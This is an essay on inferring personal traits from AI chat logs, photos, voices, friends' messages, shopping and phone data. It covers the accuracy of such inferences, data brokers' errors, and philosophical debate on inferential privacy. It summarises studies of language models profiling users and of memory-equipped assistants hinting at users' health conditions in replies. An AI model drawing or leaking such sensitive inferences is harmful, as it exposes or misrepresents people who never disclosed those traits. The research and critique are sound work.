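Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, avoided guessed labels by asking 1,057 participants in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their age group, gender and country. The participants also donated their complete ChatGPT histories. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves directly and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from Meta. They scored its inferences with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a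 model misses members of a group or puts the wrong people in it.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is less striking than it looks because the text could still contain clues to the writer's country. Many Brazilians write in Portuguese, and the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so it could have left in a question about a local bank. On age, the language model barely beat the conventional classifier.

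Llama's explanations for its answers show where its patterns came from. It tended to infer that people who asked technical questions were men and that people with fluent English were American. A supermarket at least learns from its own customers, whereas Llama applied associations from mostly Western text to people in Lagos and Karachi. It recognised only half of the women as women and placed none of the 59 participants aged 45 or over in that age group.

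For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also compared ChatGPT chats with older kinds of data. The chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while Google or YouTube searches were better for gender, religion and income. A model can infer traits even without the text of a conversation. The method in *LogToPersona* (2026) infers demographic traits and habits from one day's log of what someone did in their phone's apps, with a model small enough to run on the phone.

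People can try to protect their text before they post it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewrites the most revealing words and adds a short string that makes a model refuse to answer. On open models, this cut the accuracy of attribute inference from around 50 per cent to below 5 per cent. But part of that drop comes from refusals, which leave any remaining clues in place for a human reader or a model that the string doesn't affect.

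Tufekci's distinction still applies to language models. In *Position*, a paper on the privacy risks of these models, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) separate "indirect attribute inference", where the model deduces something from innocuous text, from "direct attribute aggregation", where it searches out facts scattered across the web. In their example of aggregation, a ChatGPT research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. This is a risk because people use pets' names to recover passwords. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy that Mireshghallah and Li reviewed, 92 per cent dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting data directly. Inference, aggregation and leaks by AI agents together accounted for less than 8 per cent.

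### Pictures and voices

Models that accept images can draw on what is in the background. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers gave o3, a model OpenAI released that year, 50 private selfies from the internet and asked where they were taken. It did much better than non-experts. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 60 people at guessing personal traits from 508 everyday videos by 58 others in China. The models did better on every trait. Their explanations were less dependable. They often cited common objects such as mobile phones, which made their guesses worse.

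*MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 such models on 36 kinds of private information and concluded that the main risk came from their reasoning rather than from what they could recognise in a picture. A model that can reason can connect details from different photographs. This combines aggregation and inference in a single step, and it would be hard to tell afterwards which of them produced the result.

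The evidence on voices is weaker than it first appears. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) played 22,064 recordings, mostly from public lectures, to 13 models. Their headline figure, 92.89 per cent accuracy on gender, is the average for the nine open-source models. Most human listeners can also tell a speaker's gender, and few speakers try to hide it.

| Trait inferred from the voice | Average of nine open-source models | Best of all 13 models |
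|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 96% |
| Health status | 43% | 50% |
| Age | 31% | 50% |
| Social stratum | 27% | 47% |
| Accent | 26% | 54% |
| Income | 26% | 61% |
| Weight | 25% | 44% |
| Education | 15% | 58% |

Wang and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure, so a low score can mean that a model declined to guess. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight and scored zero. But refusals don't explain every low score, and how much can be inferred from a voice evidently depends a great deal on the model. Qwen2-Audio almost never refused and was right about education only 11.5 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a later model from the same family, reached 58 per cent.

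### People who shared nothing

A person who posts no text, pictures or recordings still has friends who do, and friends can reveal what that person never disclosed, as Tufekci noted of people who never joined Facebook.

Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky tested this on Twitter in *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*. They found users who had stated a trait in their profile or tweets, then trained classifiers to predict it using only the tweets other people sent to those users. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the users' own tweets and on their friends' tweets in general. The scores are again F1, but out of 100.

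| Trait | Guessing the commonest group | User's own tweets | Friends' tweets | Tweets sent to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68.4 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 77.6 |
| Religion | 9.7 | 25.9 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| Diet | 17.0 | 31.2 | 29.3 | 31.9 |
| Extroversion | 78.7 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 79.1 |

Other people's tweets predicted a user's gender and religion better than the user's own tweets did. Part of the reason is that friends address people as "bro" or "ladies", which more or less discloses their gender for them. None of the sources did much better than guessing on extroversion. The user's own tweets were clearly best only for age, with a typical error of about four years, compared with more than five for incoming tweets.

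Every user in this study had an account and at least 100 incoming tweets, and had stated the trait somewhere, so the scores may be too optimistic for someone who avoids social media altogether. Jurgens and colleagues also tested a strange remedy, in which users can hide a trait by recruiting new contacts whose messages suggest the opposite. Those users would be choosing whom to talk to in order to mislead a classifier.

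A company can hold information about someone who has no account, in what is usually called a "shadow profile". Tufekci's example of uploaded contact lists shows how one can begin. When Facebook finds the same non-member's number in twenty people's contact lists, it is aggregating, because each list contains the number. If it then concludes that she is probably a Catholic because most of the twenty are, it is modelling, using evidence and a pattern that she did not supply. Kosinski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a person's position in a network of Facebook friends predicted sexual orientation.

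AI assistants can also reveal information about people who haven't written anything themselves. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) tested assistants that answer routine messages for a user and remember facts about that user's life. An assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the travel coordinator can guess the condition even though the assistant never mentioned it. The researchers gave five models memories of ten invented users, each containing signs of one sensitive trait, and had another model read the replies and try to name the trait. They subtracted from its success rate the rate at which it named the trait when the assistant's memory contained no sign of it.

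When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the trait outright in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A simulated reader given three guesses and five versions of the reply could still infer it in 25, 16 and 16 per cent of cases respectively. The users were also simulated, and the figures cover only tasks that the assistant could have completed without using the sensitive information. Huang and colleagues point out that the assistant could often be just as helpful and leave no clue, for instance by asking whether the room has a fridge without saying what it is for.

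## How often the inferences are right

Researchers usually score a model on how well it separates people who have a trait from people who don't. For someone the model has flagged, the relevant figure is how often its flags are correct. When a trait is rare, these two figures can differ widely.

Suppose that 3 per cent of 10,000 people have a medical condition, and that a model flags 80 per cent of those who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't.

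| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,210 people the model flags, 240 have the condition, or about 20 per cent. Healthy people outnumber those with the condition by 32 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces many more false positives than there are people with the condition.

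A company selling this model could truthfully call it 90 per cent accurate, because it labels 8,970 of the 10,000 people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 97 per cent accurate. Four out of five flags are wrong, although a flagged person is still between six and seven times as likely to have the condition as someone picked at random.

The same model would be right much more often about a more common trait. If 30 per cent of people had the condition, 77 per cent of the flags would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the figure in the original example to 71 per cent, although a stricter threshold usually misses more of the people who have the trait. A claim about a model's accuracy therefore means little without the base rate and the false-alarm rate.

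### The Target pregnancy story

The best-known commercial inference comes without either figure. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times* article, described the work of Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retailer Target. In 2002 two marketers asked Pole whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she didn't want the company to know. They hoped to reach women in the second trimester, before other retailers learned of the births from public records.

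Pole trained his model on the women in Target's baby-shower registry, who had told the company their due dates. He found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, whose purchases together let him give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. He then scored every regular female shopper in the national database and listed tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

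About a year later, according to Duhigg, a man walked into a Target store near Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs that the company had sent to his daughter, who was still at school. He accused the store of encouraging her to get pregnant. When the manager rang a few days later to apologise again, the father apologised to him and said his daughter was due in August. Duhigg attributes the story to one employee who took part in the conversation. He names neither the employee nor the family, and gives no evidence that Pole's model had selected the daughter. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but declined to say which.

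Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who ran the conference where Pole presented the project and introduced Pole to the reporter. Siegel considers the link between the model and the daughter unsubstantiated. He also points out that Target hid its baby offers among unrelated ones, so a father should not have noticed them. But Duhigg doesn't say when Target began mixing the offers, and the daughter's coupons may have come earlier. Even a poor model would pick out some pregnant teenagers if it were applied to a whole country's shoppers.

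Nobody reported an error rate for Target's pregnancy model. The one figure in Duhigg's article is an 87 per cent chance of pregnancy for "Jenny Ward", a shopper whom a Target employee made up as an example. Target did test mailings on a random sample from Pole's list, but Duhigg describes only how the women reacted, not how many were pregnant. An executive told him that some women reacted badly, so Target began advertising lawn mowers next to nappies. The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, suggests that Target did this because many of the booklets were going to women who weren't pregnant. Both explanations could be true. The story shows that Target built a pregnancy model and found it worth using, but not how often the model was right.

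### Data brokers' segments

Independent researchers have checked commercial inferences against what people say about themselves. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) examined more than 90 audience segments from 19 data brokers. Brokers attach labels to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. In late 2016 the researchers matched labelled cookies to members of a paid survey panel, who had stated their age, gender and interests. In a separate test, they asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's advertisement to men aged 25 to 54, and let the platforms choose the data and websites.

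| Segment | Average share who belonged in it | Estimated share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54, through ad-buying platforms | 59% | 26.5% |
| Men aged 25–54, brokers' labels alone | 24% | 26.5% |
| Men | 42% | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 11% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 26% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 87% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 73% | 56% |

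The brokers' labels for men were right less than half the time. Shared computers explain part of this, since accuracy was 37 per cent in households with children and 51 per cent in those without. The panel's make-up may also have contributed, because if it had more women than men, random labels would also have been right less than half the time.

Labels for interests look far more accurate, mainly because almost anyone counts as interested. A person was counted as interested in sport if they played, watched or wanted to read about any sport. The comparison with the population is also unreliable. Neumann and colleagues assumed that 56 per cent of people were interested in travel because 56 per cent of Australians hold a passport, but they counted a panel member as interested if that person had expressed a wish to travel even once. If the true share is nearer 70 per cent, the brokers' labels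 added almost nothing.

Neumann says in The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers* that many brokers' profiles in 2024 were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier. The chief privacy officer of Acxiom, one of the largest brokers, calls the company's inferences "informed guesses". Arielle Garcia, a former privacy executive in advertising, asked a large broker for her file, which described her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two. She is married, has no children and has no Asian ancestry. Garcia has also seen one person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one. She blames the brokers' incentives, because a person in more categories is easier to sell.

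For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher used a Californian privacy law to request their personal data from brokers. Four brokers sent vague inferences, with several age ranges or contradictory interests, and two wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. These results cover only one person, so they illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

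Neumann and Tucker found in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* that brokers profile richer people, more educated people and homeowners more accurately. The published study covers 15 brokers and five field tests. In a summary of it, co-author Sapiezynski (2024) adds that better-off people are more likely to have a profile at all.

### When a mostly wrong segment pays

These errors often don't matter to an advertiser, because targeting a segment only has to be more profitable than the alternative. In the medical example, suppose a leaflet costs $1 to send and each one that reaches a person with the condition brings in $8 on average. Sending leaflets to all 10,000 people would lose $7,600. Sending them only to the 1,210 flagged people would make $710, even though four in five would go to people without the condition. On Fung's account, Target was making much the same bet with its coupons.

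Whether targeting saves advertisers money depends on the price of the data. Neumann and colleagues estimated that a thousand banner advertisements cost $4.20 with targeting and $1.67 without. Targeting through the ad-buying platforms more than doubled the share of viewers who were men of the right age, but a thousand views by such men still cost about $7.10 with targeting and $6.30 without. Video advertisements are more expensive, so avoiding wasted views saves more, and targeting cut the cost of a thousand views by these men from about $45 to $32. These are industry averages from the late 2010s, and the researchers advise each company to calculate its own.

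The reply also covers only the advertiser's costs. The advertiser loses a dollar on each of the 970 healthy people and has no reason to find out who they are. Those people may throw the leaflet away and forget it. But if the advertiser sells the list to an insurer, the same rate of errors could cost each of them much more than a dollar, and the insurer may not know about the errors.

### Platforms and phones

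Facebook and Google have more data than a broker because they observe their own users directly. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead (2019) asked a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users to look up the interests the company had listed for them. Fifty-nine per cent said the list described them very or somewhat accurately, and 27 per cent said it did not. Facebook had given about half of the users a political label, and 73 per cent of those labelled considered it accurate. Self-described moderates were the most likely to say theirs was inaccurate.

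Facebook had also assigned a fifth of the users a "multicultural affinity", meaning an interest in African American, Hispanic or Asian American culture. Only 57 per cent of these users said they belonged to the racial or ethnic group concerned, so the label is a poor guide to ethnicity. However, Facebook said the label described people's activity, and 60 per cent of these users did report a strong affinity.

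Judging a whole list as "somewhat accurate" can hide many mistakes, so other researchers have asked about one interest at a time. Aafaq Sabir and colleagues at North Carolina State University set up test accounts and found that a third of the interests Facebook inferred were wrong or irrelevant. Among 146 real users, the figure was 29 per cent, Search Engine Land reported.

*Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) reports a worse result for Google, Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. More than 150 people rated 45,310 of the interests assigned to them from 1 to 5, and fewer than half were relevant. The two studies may differ partly because of the rating scale, since a real interest can be too weak to count as relevant. The study also found that the platforms can tell which interests are more relevant but do not show this to users or advertisers,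 so the advertisements people see may be based on better guesses than their profiles suggest. A simple method that gave each person 25 general interests, based on the websites they visited most, was more accurate than any of the four platforms.

Nobody outside the companies can settle how accurate their labels are. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) note in *Into the Unknown* that advertising platforms publish no accuracy estimates and that outside audits disagree. Audits of the labels also miss people who haven't been given one. Google Ads classes users as male, female or unknown, and the unknown group probably has a higher share of non-binary people, and of people who are poor and rarely online, than the labelled groups.

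Wrong inferences can also lead to more wrong inferences. In a book extract published by Nautilus, the web consultant Sara Wachter-Boettcher recalls that in 2012 Google listed her as a man aged 35 to 44, when she was a woman of 28. Other women who read about technology found the same. If a system counts such women as men, its data will show even more men on technology websites, and it will be more likely to mislabel the next woman who visits one. Wachter-Boettcher presents this as a risk and doesn't know how often it happened.

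In the newest audit, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 Americans installed an app that read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photographs. Two of Meta's Llama models then produced five inferences about each person from this data, and the participants rated the inferences.

| Participants' rating | Share of inferences |
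|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Radway and colleagues compare their 48.8 per cent with the 24.4 per cent that brokers achieved for age and gender together. The comparison favours the models because what they inferred was left open, and a further step selected the inferences most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, whereas the brokers had to answer a fixed question. Almost a quarter of the inferences concerned "you or someone close to you", which is easier to get right. Others were barely inferences. One repeated the number of a participant's car insurance policy, which must have been somewhere in the data.

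Even so, some of the correct inferences were serious, including one that identified a participant's attention disorder and the drug taken for it. The researchers consider their results a minimum, since a large company would have far more data and computing power, and both models are well behind the best ones now available. The most common mistakes were about money, often because a model inferred that someone who lived in a rich area was rich. These made up a third of the inaccuracies, though the sample contained unusually many people on low incomes.

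### Traits and future events

All of these audits concern things that were already true or false at the time of the prediction. Pregnancy changes what a shopper buys, so her purchases are evidence of an existing fact. But whether her family will face eviction in six years depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as a landlord's decision to sell. Tufekci's examples include both inferences about a voter's present traits, such as anxiety about crime, and forecasts, such as how likely she is to switch parties.

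*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well anyone can forecast events in people's lives. The challenge used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. For some families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, any eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for other families, whose results the organisers had withheld.

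The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables, including the mother's education and how the child or family was doing when the child was nine, did almost as well as the best entries.

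Few companies know as much about a family's life as these teams did, so the result gives good reason to doubt commercial forecasts of this kind. But the teams had only a few thousand families to learn from, and the challenge took place in 2017. A larger dataset would still miss events that happen after data collection ends. Lundberg and colleagues partly addressed these limitations in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), for which they interviewed 40 of the families. They concluded that many life outcomes will remain hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

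Present traits can be as hard to predict as future events. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45, about the same as for predicting openness, a present trait, from Facebook Likes. The two kinds of prediction differ more clearly in what counts as a mistake. A model that classifies a healthy woman as ill is wrong at the time. If a model gives a family a 30 per cent chance of eviction and the family stays, that doesn't make the estimate wrong, and only the results for many such families can show whether it was a good one.

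### Exposure and misrepresentation

An inference about a hidden trait exposes the person if it is correct and misrepresents them if it is false. In the medical example, the model labels 240 people as ill correctly and 970 wrongly. Nobody can tell from the list alone which are which, so an employer who trusted it would treat all 1,210 as ill. The 240 could complain that the employer had learned something private, and the other 970 could complain that it had judged them by a condition they didn't have.

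The Record gives examples of both wrong and right inferences. A marketing executive found that data brokers had listed him as a heavy drinker and smoker. He is neither, and he fears that the label could raise his insurance premiums. A cremation company sent advertisements to someone in Connecticut who had just finished chemotherapy.

Making the model more accurate helps the people it misrepresents but not the people it exposes. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would misrepresent 97 people instead of 970 but still expose 240. Those 240 would find the inference harder to deny, since 71 per cent of the model's positive inferences would now be right. The improvement might also require more data about everyone. A person who wants to correct a false inference may have to disclose the truth.

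People seem to dislike false inferences more than true ones. Hitlin and colleagues found that 78 per cent of users who considered their Facebook list inaccurate were uncomfortable with it, compared with 48 per cent of those who considered it accurate. In the study by Radway and colleagues, participants were comfortable with 66 per cent of the accurate inferences and 27 per cent of the extremely inaccurate ones. But many of the accurate inferences were about things that participants didn't mind others knowing, such as their line of work. When an accurate inference did make someone uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was private. False inferences didn't always bother people. One participant whose income the model had overestimated was pleased to seem rich, though another worried about the tax authorities and burglars.

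Neumann and Tucker use their finding about income to argue that if brokers are mostly right about the rich and mostly wrong about the poor, then privacy in the sense of not being accurately profiled is "a 'rich' person's concern", and poorer people may have more to fear from mistakes. But their data don't show who suffers most from an accurate profile. A correct inference that someone is in debt could do a poor person more harm than a wrong guess about age.

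A single inference can also misrepresent one person and expose another. About 12 per cent of the inaccuracies that Radway and colleagues recorded were facts about someone else. The models inferred that one participant probably owned or rode a horse, from photographs that actually showed the participant's daughter. If the photographs had shown her at a clinic, the same mistake would have misrepresented the parent and exposed the child.

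## Whether an inference can violate privacy at all

An inference can expose a trait that someone kept to herself without necessarily violating her privacy. Some of the computer scientists who know most about protecting personal data think that inferences from general patterns never violate privacy. In their view, she has lost no privacy if anyone could have reached the same conclusion without her record.

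### Differential privacy and the smoker

Statistical agencies want to publish useful figures without revealing anything about the individuals behind them. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict test, under which a disclosure has taken place if the statistics let someone determine a person's record "more accurately than is possible without access" to those statistics (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*).

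No useful publication can pass that test, because nobody can control what readers already know. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork used the American radio presenter Terry Gross as an example. Suppose someone knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can then work out Gross's exact height from a table of average heights, even though she is not in the data.

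In 2006 Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy, which limits only what someone can learn because a particular person's record was included. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. M turns the data into published figures and adds random noise on the way. Pr is the probability, given that noise, that the published result falls within S. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the agency chooses, with smaller values giving more protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including your record can make any result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that you were in the data can end up no surer than 52.5 per cent.

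Suppose a study follows 10,000 smokers, of whom 1,500 develop lung cancer, and 10,000 non-smokers, of whom 150 do. To satisfy the definition with an ε of 0.1, the researchers can add noise that typically changes each count by about 10. They might publish 1,491 and 158. One person changes a count by at most 1, which the noise hides, but the published counts still show that smokers get lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers.

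An insurer that knew only the overall rate of about 8 per cent can now use the study to put a smoker's risk at 15 per cent, whether the smoker took part or refused. Differential privacy does not prevent that inference, and its inventors never intended it to.

Ten specialists defended this limit in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), using the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can conclude that his risk is raised. That finding predates his birth, so it cannot have relied on his data. The specialists write that calling the conclusion a violation of his privacy would "define science to be a privacy attack".

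This argument is powerful because almost any discovery about people in general improves someone's guess about a particular person. If that alone violated privacy, every medical trial would violate the privacy of millions of people who took no part in it, and no technical safeguard could prevent this without making the trial useless.

### Predicting ethnicity from a name and address

The ten specialists were responding to a working paper by Christopher Kenny and colleagues. In April 2021 the US Census Bureau had released test data from a new system, based on differential privacy, for the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues studied how the system affected the drawing of electoral districts and whether it stopped people from predicting a voter's ethnicity.

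They used a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines how common a person's surname is in each ethnic group with the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood. The arithmetic is the same as for the supermarket's pregnancy signals. In an invented country, 20 per cent of people are Black and the rest are white, and one woman has a surname and a neighbourhood that are both more common among Black people.

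| What someone knows about her | Probability that she is Black |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Her surname | 40% |
| Her neighbourhood | 60% |
| Her surname and her neighbourhood | 80% |

If noise in the census figures changed the neighbourhood's Black share from 60 to 58 per cent, the final estimate would fall only to 79 per cent. Kenny and colleagues found much the same with real data. For about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, predictions based on the new system's data were as accurate as those based on the 2010 census. They concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

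Bun and colleagues replied that the result showed the system working as intended, because the census is supposed to reveal the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods. They argue that a prediction based on it "is not about the individual" and doesn't stay the same when she moves. In the invented country, moving to a neighbourhood where 10 per cent of residents were Black would lower her estimate from 80 to 23 per cent, although her ethnicity would be the same.

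They are right that the test couldn't show a leak of anyone's census answers. To find one, Kenny and colleagues would have had to show that the published figures revealed more about people whose answers were in the census than about similar people whose answers weren't. In the version of their paper published in *Science Advances* later that year, Kenny and colleagues make the narrower point that the system does not prevent accurate predictions of ethnicity.

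But the strength of the protection for census answers depends on ε. The Bureau released versions of the test data with a total ε of 4.5 and of 12.2 across all the published figures. At 12.2, e^ε is nearly 200,000, so the inequality alone guarantees very little. That guarantee describes the worst case, and the system may protect answers much better in practice. The specialists were comparing it with the 2010 safeguards, which they considered roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses.

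The claim that the prediction is not about the individual is harder to accept. The relationship between names, places and ethnicity is about a population, but once someone writes "80 per cent" beside a particular voter's name, the figure is a claim about her, even if it is a poor one, and a campaign or a landlord can treat her accordingly.

### Applying the rule to a named person

In the story of Mr S, researchers learn that smoking causes cancer, somebody tells an insurer that Mr S smokes, and the insurer applies the rule to him and then raises his premium. These are separate acts by different people, and the researchers can be blameless even if the insurer isn't. Bun and colleagues explicitly defend both learning the rule and applying it to an individual smoker, but the worry about outlawing science supports only the first.

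The example also makes the insurer's inference look unusually innocent. It is well known that smoking causes cancer, so Mr S can foresee what people will conclude if they see him smoke. A shopper who buys unscented soap and ginger biscuits has no similar reason to expect that someone will infer she is pregnant. She may also have good reason to keep a pregnancy from her employer, and the prediction is about her present condition, not a general risk.

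Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, addressed such cases in 2016 blog posts. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a course on data privacy, lists one of these posts as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. In a well-known attack, researchers took a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and ran it in reverse to guess patients' genetic markers from their doses and other details. Such an attack can also work on patients who were never in the training data.

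McSherry separates your secrets, which nobody can learn without your data, from secrets about you, which other people's data may be enough to reveal. Differential privacy protects only your secrets. This distinction clearly describes what the mathematics does and leaves room for an inference to be harmful, but it doesn't show that people have no privacy interest in secrets about them. A woman's pregnancy matters to her in the same way whether a supermarket learned of it from her medical file or from her shopping.

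The boundary is also less sharp when people's records are closely connected. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) studies "inferential privacy", which limits how much a publication can change anyone's beliefs about a person's data, including through what it reveals about other people. Differential privacy gives the same guarantee when everyone's data are independent, but can give a much weaker one when they are correlated.

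Suppose 50 people live in a care home, and an infection either spreads to all of them or to none. The home publishes the number of cases under differential privacy, with an ε of 0.1. Removing one resident's record changes the result very little, but all 50 records move together, so the published number can shift a reader's odds of an outbreak by a factor of up to e^(50 × 0.1), or about 148. A reader who thought there was an even chance of an outbreak could become more than 99 per cent sure that a particular resident was infected. A strict defender of differential privacy could correctly say that the reader would have learned this from the other 49 records anyway. But that would not comfort the resident, and the "general pattern" here is a fact about the other people in the same home.

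Ghosh and Kleinberg prove limits on how much protection is lost when a reader of the published data knows only certain kinds of correlation. Their guarantee applies to publishing data, so it wouldn't stop a company from applying an existing model to a new customer.

In *Predictive privacy* (2021), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff proposes that predicting sensitive information about someone from many other people's data violates that person's predictive privacy if it is done against their will or without their knowledge and leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, he calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists". A company can promise people that nobody will ever extract their records from its model, and so persuade them to supply the data it needs to make predictions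 about everyone else.

Mühlhoff also objects to the reasoning. Statistics describe a population and give each possibility a probability, whereas a company that treats a customer as pregnant is betting on one possibility. He calls the step from the probabilities to the bet the "prediction gap". A later paper, *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023), illustrates it with an observer who bets that Alice, a smoker, is more likely to develop cancer. The example is odd because the observer has only given Alice a probability. The gap he described in 2021 opens when an insurer treats her as if she were already ill and refuses to cover her.

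The main difficulty with predictive privacy is how much it covers. A doctor who uses published trials to predict that an unconscious patient is bleeding internally does so without the patient's knowledge, and the prediction affects the patient's well-being. Mühlhoff's comments on his definition suggest that he has only adverse decisions in mind, which would excuse the doctor. But then the harm seems to come from the decision, and laws on discrimination or insurance might deal with it without a new kind of privacy. If a prediction that nobody acts on could be a violation, that would show that inference is wrong in itself, but Mühlhoff deliberately leaves this question open.

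### Inference from what people make public

Much of the philosophical debate about that case goes back to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that people waive their right to privacy over anything they leave in the open, even by accident. She also thought nobody violates a person's right to privacy "by simply knowing something" about them.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reject the first claim. They argue that people can waive a right only intentionally, so a person who publishes one fact without realising that it reveals another has waived her right over the first fact only. Their test case is Annabel, an actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. She posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research, not knowing that an expert could diagnose her from it. Brian, an expert, does so and tells the newspapers. Rumbold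 and Wilson conclude that he violates her right to privacy, although he used only what she had published.

They also had a real case in mind. In 2014 the Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar, which scanned the public tweets of people a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. After protests, it closed the app permanently within nine days of its launch.

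Brian both infers and publishes, so the wrong might lie only in the publishing. Rumbold and Wilson therefore imagine Annabel at a party with Sherlock Holmes, who works out her condition from her stories and tells nobody. They accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy if he makes any effort to work it out while knowing that she wants to keep it private. But they add that an infringement can be justified, that nobody has a duty to avoid conclusions they cannot help drawing, and that the duty applies only where there is reason to think the person wanted the information kept private.

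In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Jakob Mainz (2022) uses the Holmes case to argue against Rumbold and Wilson. He describes Tim, who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. Tim also knows that if he learns that his neighbour Jones, who keeps his politics private, drives one, he won't be able to stop himself from inferring how Jones votes. On Rumbold and Wilson's account, Tim ought to look away from the driveway and put his fingers in his ears when Jones talks about his truck, even though Jones wants to talk about it.

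This objection works well against a duty for neighbours, but less well against one for organisations. Tim has to keep himself from having a thought, whereas a supermarket only has to refrain from building a pregnancy model, a project that needs a statistician and a budget. Another objection, suggested by the title of Hanin's *Privacy Rights Forfeiture* (2022), is that people might lose a privacy right through carelessness without waiving it. Hanin asks whether an actress in Annabel's position still has the right. Rumbold and Wilson compare her to someone who leaves the keys in a car, which doesn't entitle anyone to drive it away.

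Mainz defends the opposite view. Under what he calls the Inference Principle, anyone who has obtained information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He gives the example of Smith, who tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys have failed, which Smith didn't realise he was revealing. Tom was entitled to know about the dialysis and to read medical textbooks, so Mainz cannot see which step could have violated Smith's right to privacy. He adds that a mere thought cannot violate a right. He thinks the same applies to computers, so Tim may train a model on public data and let it calculate how Jones votes.

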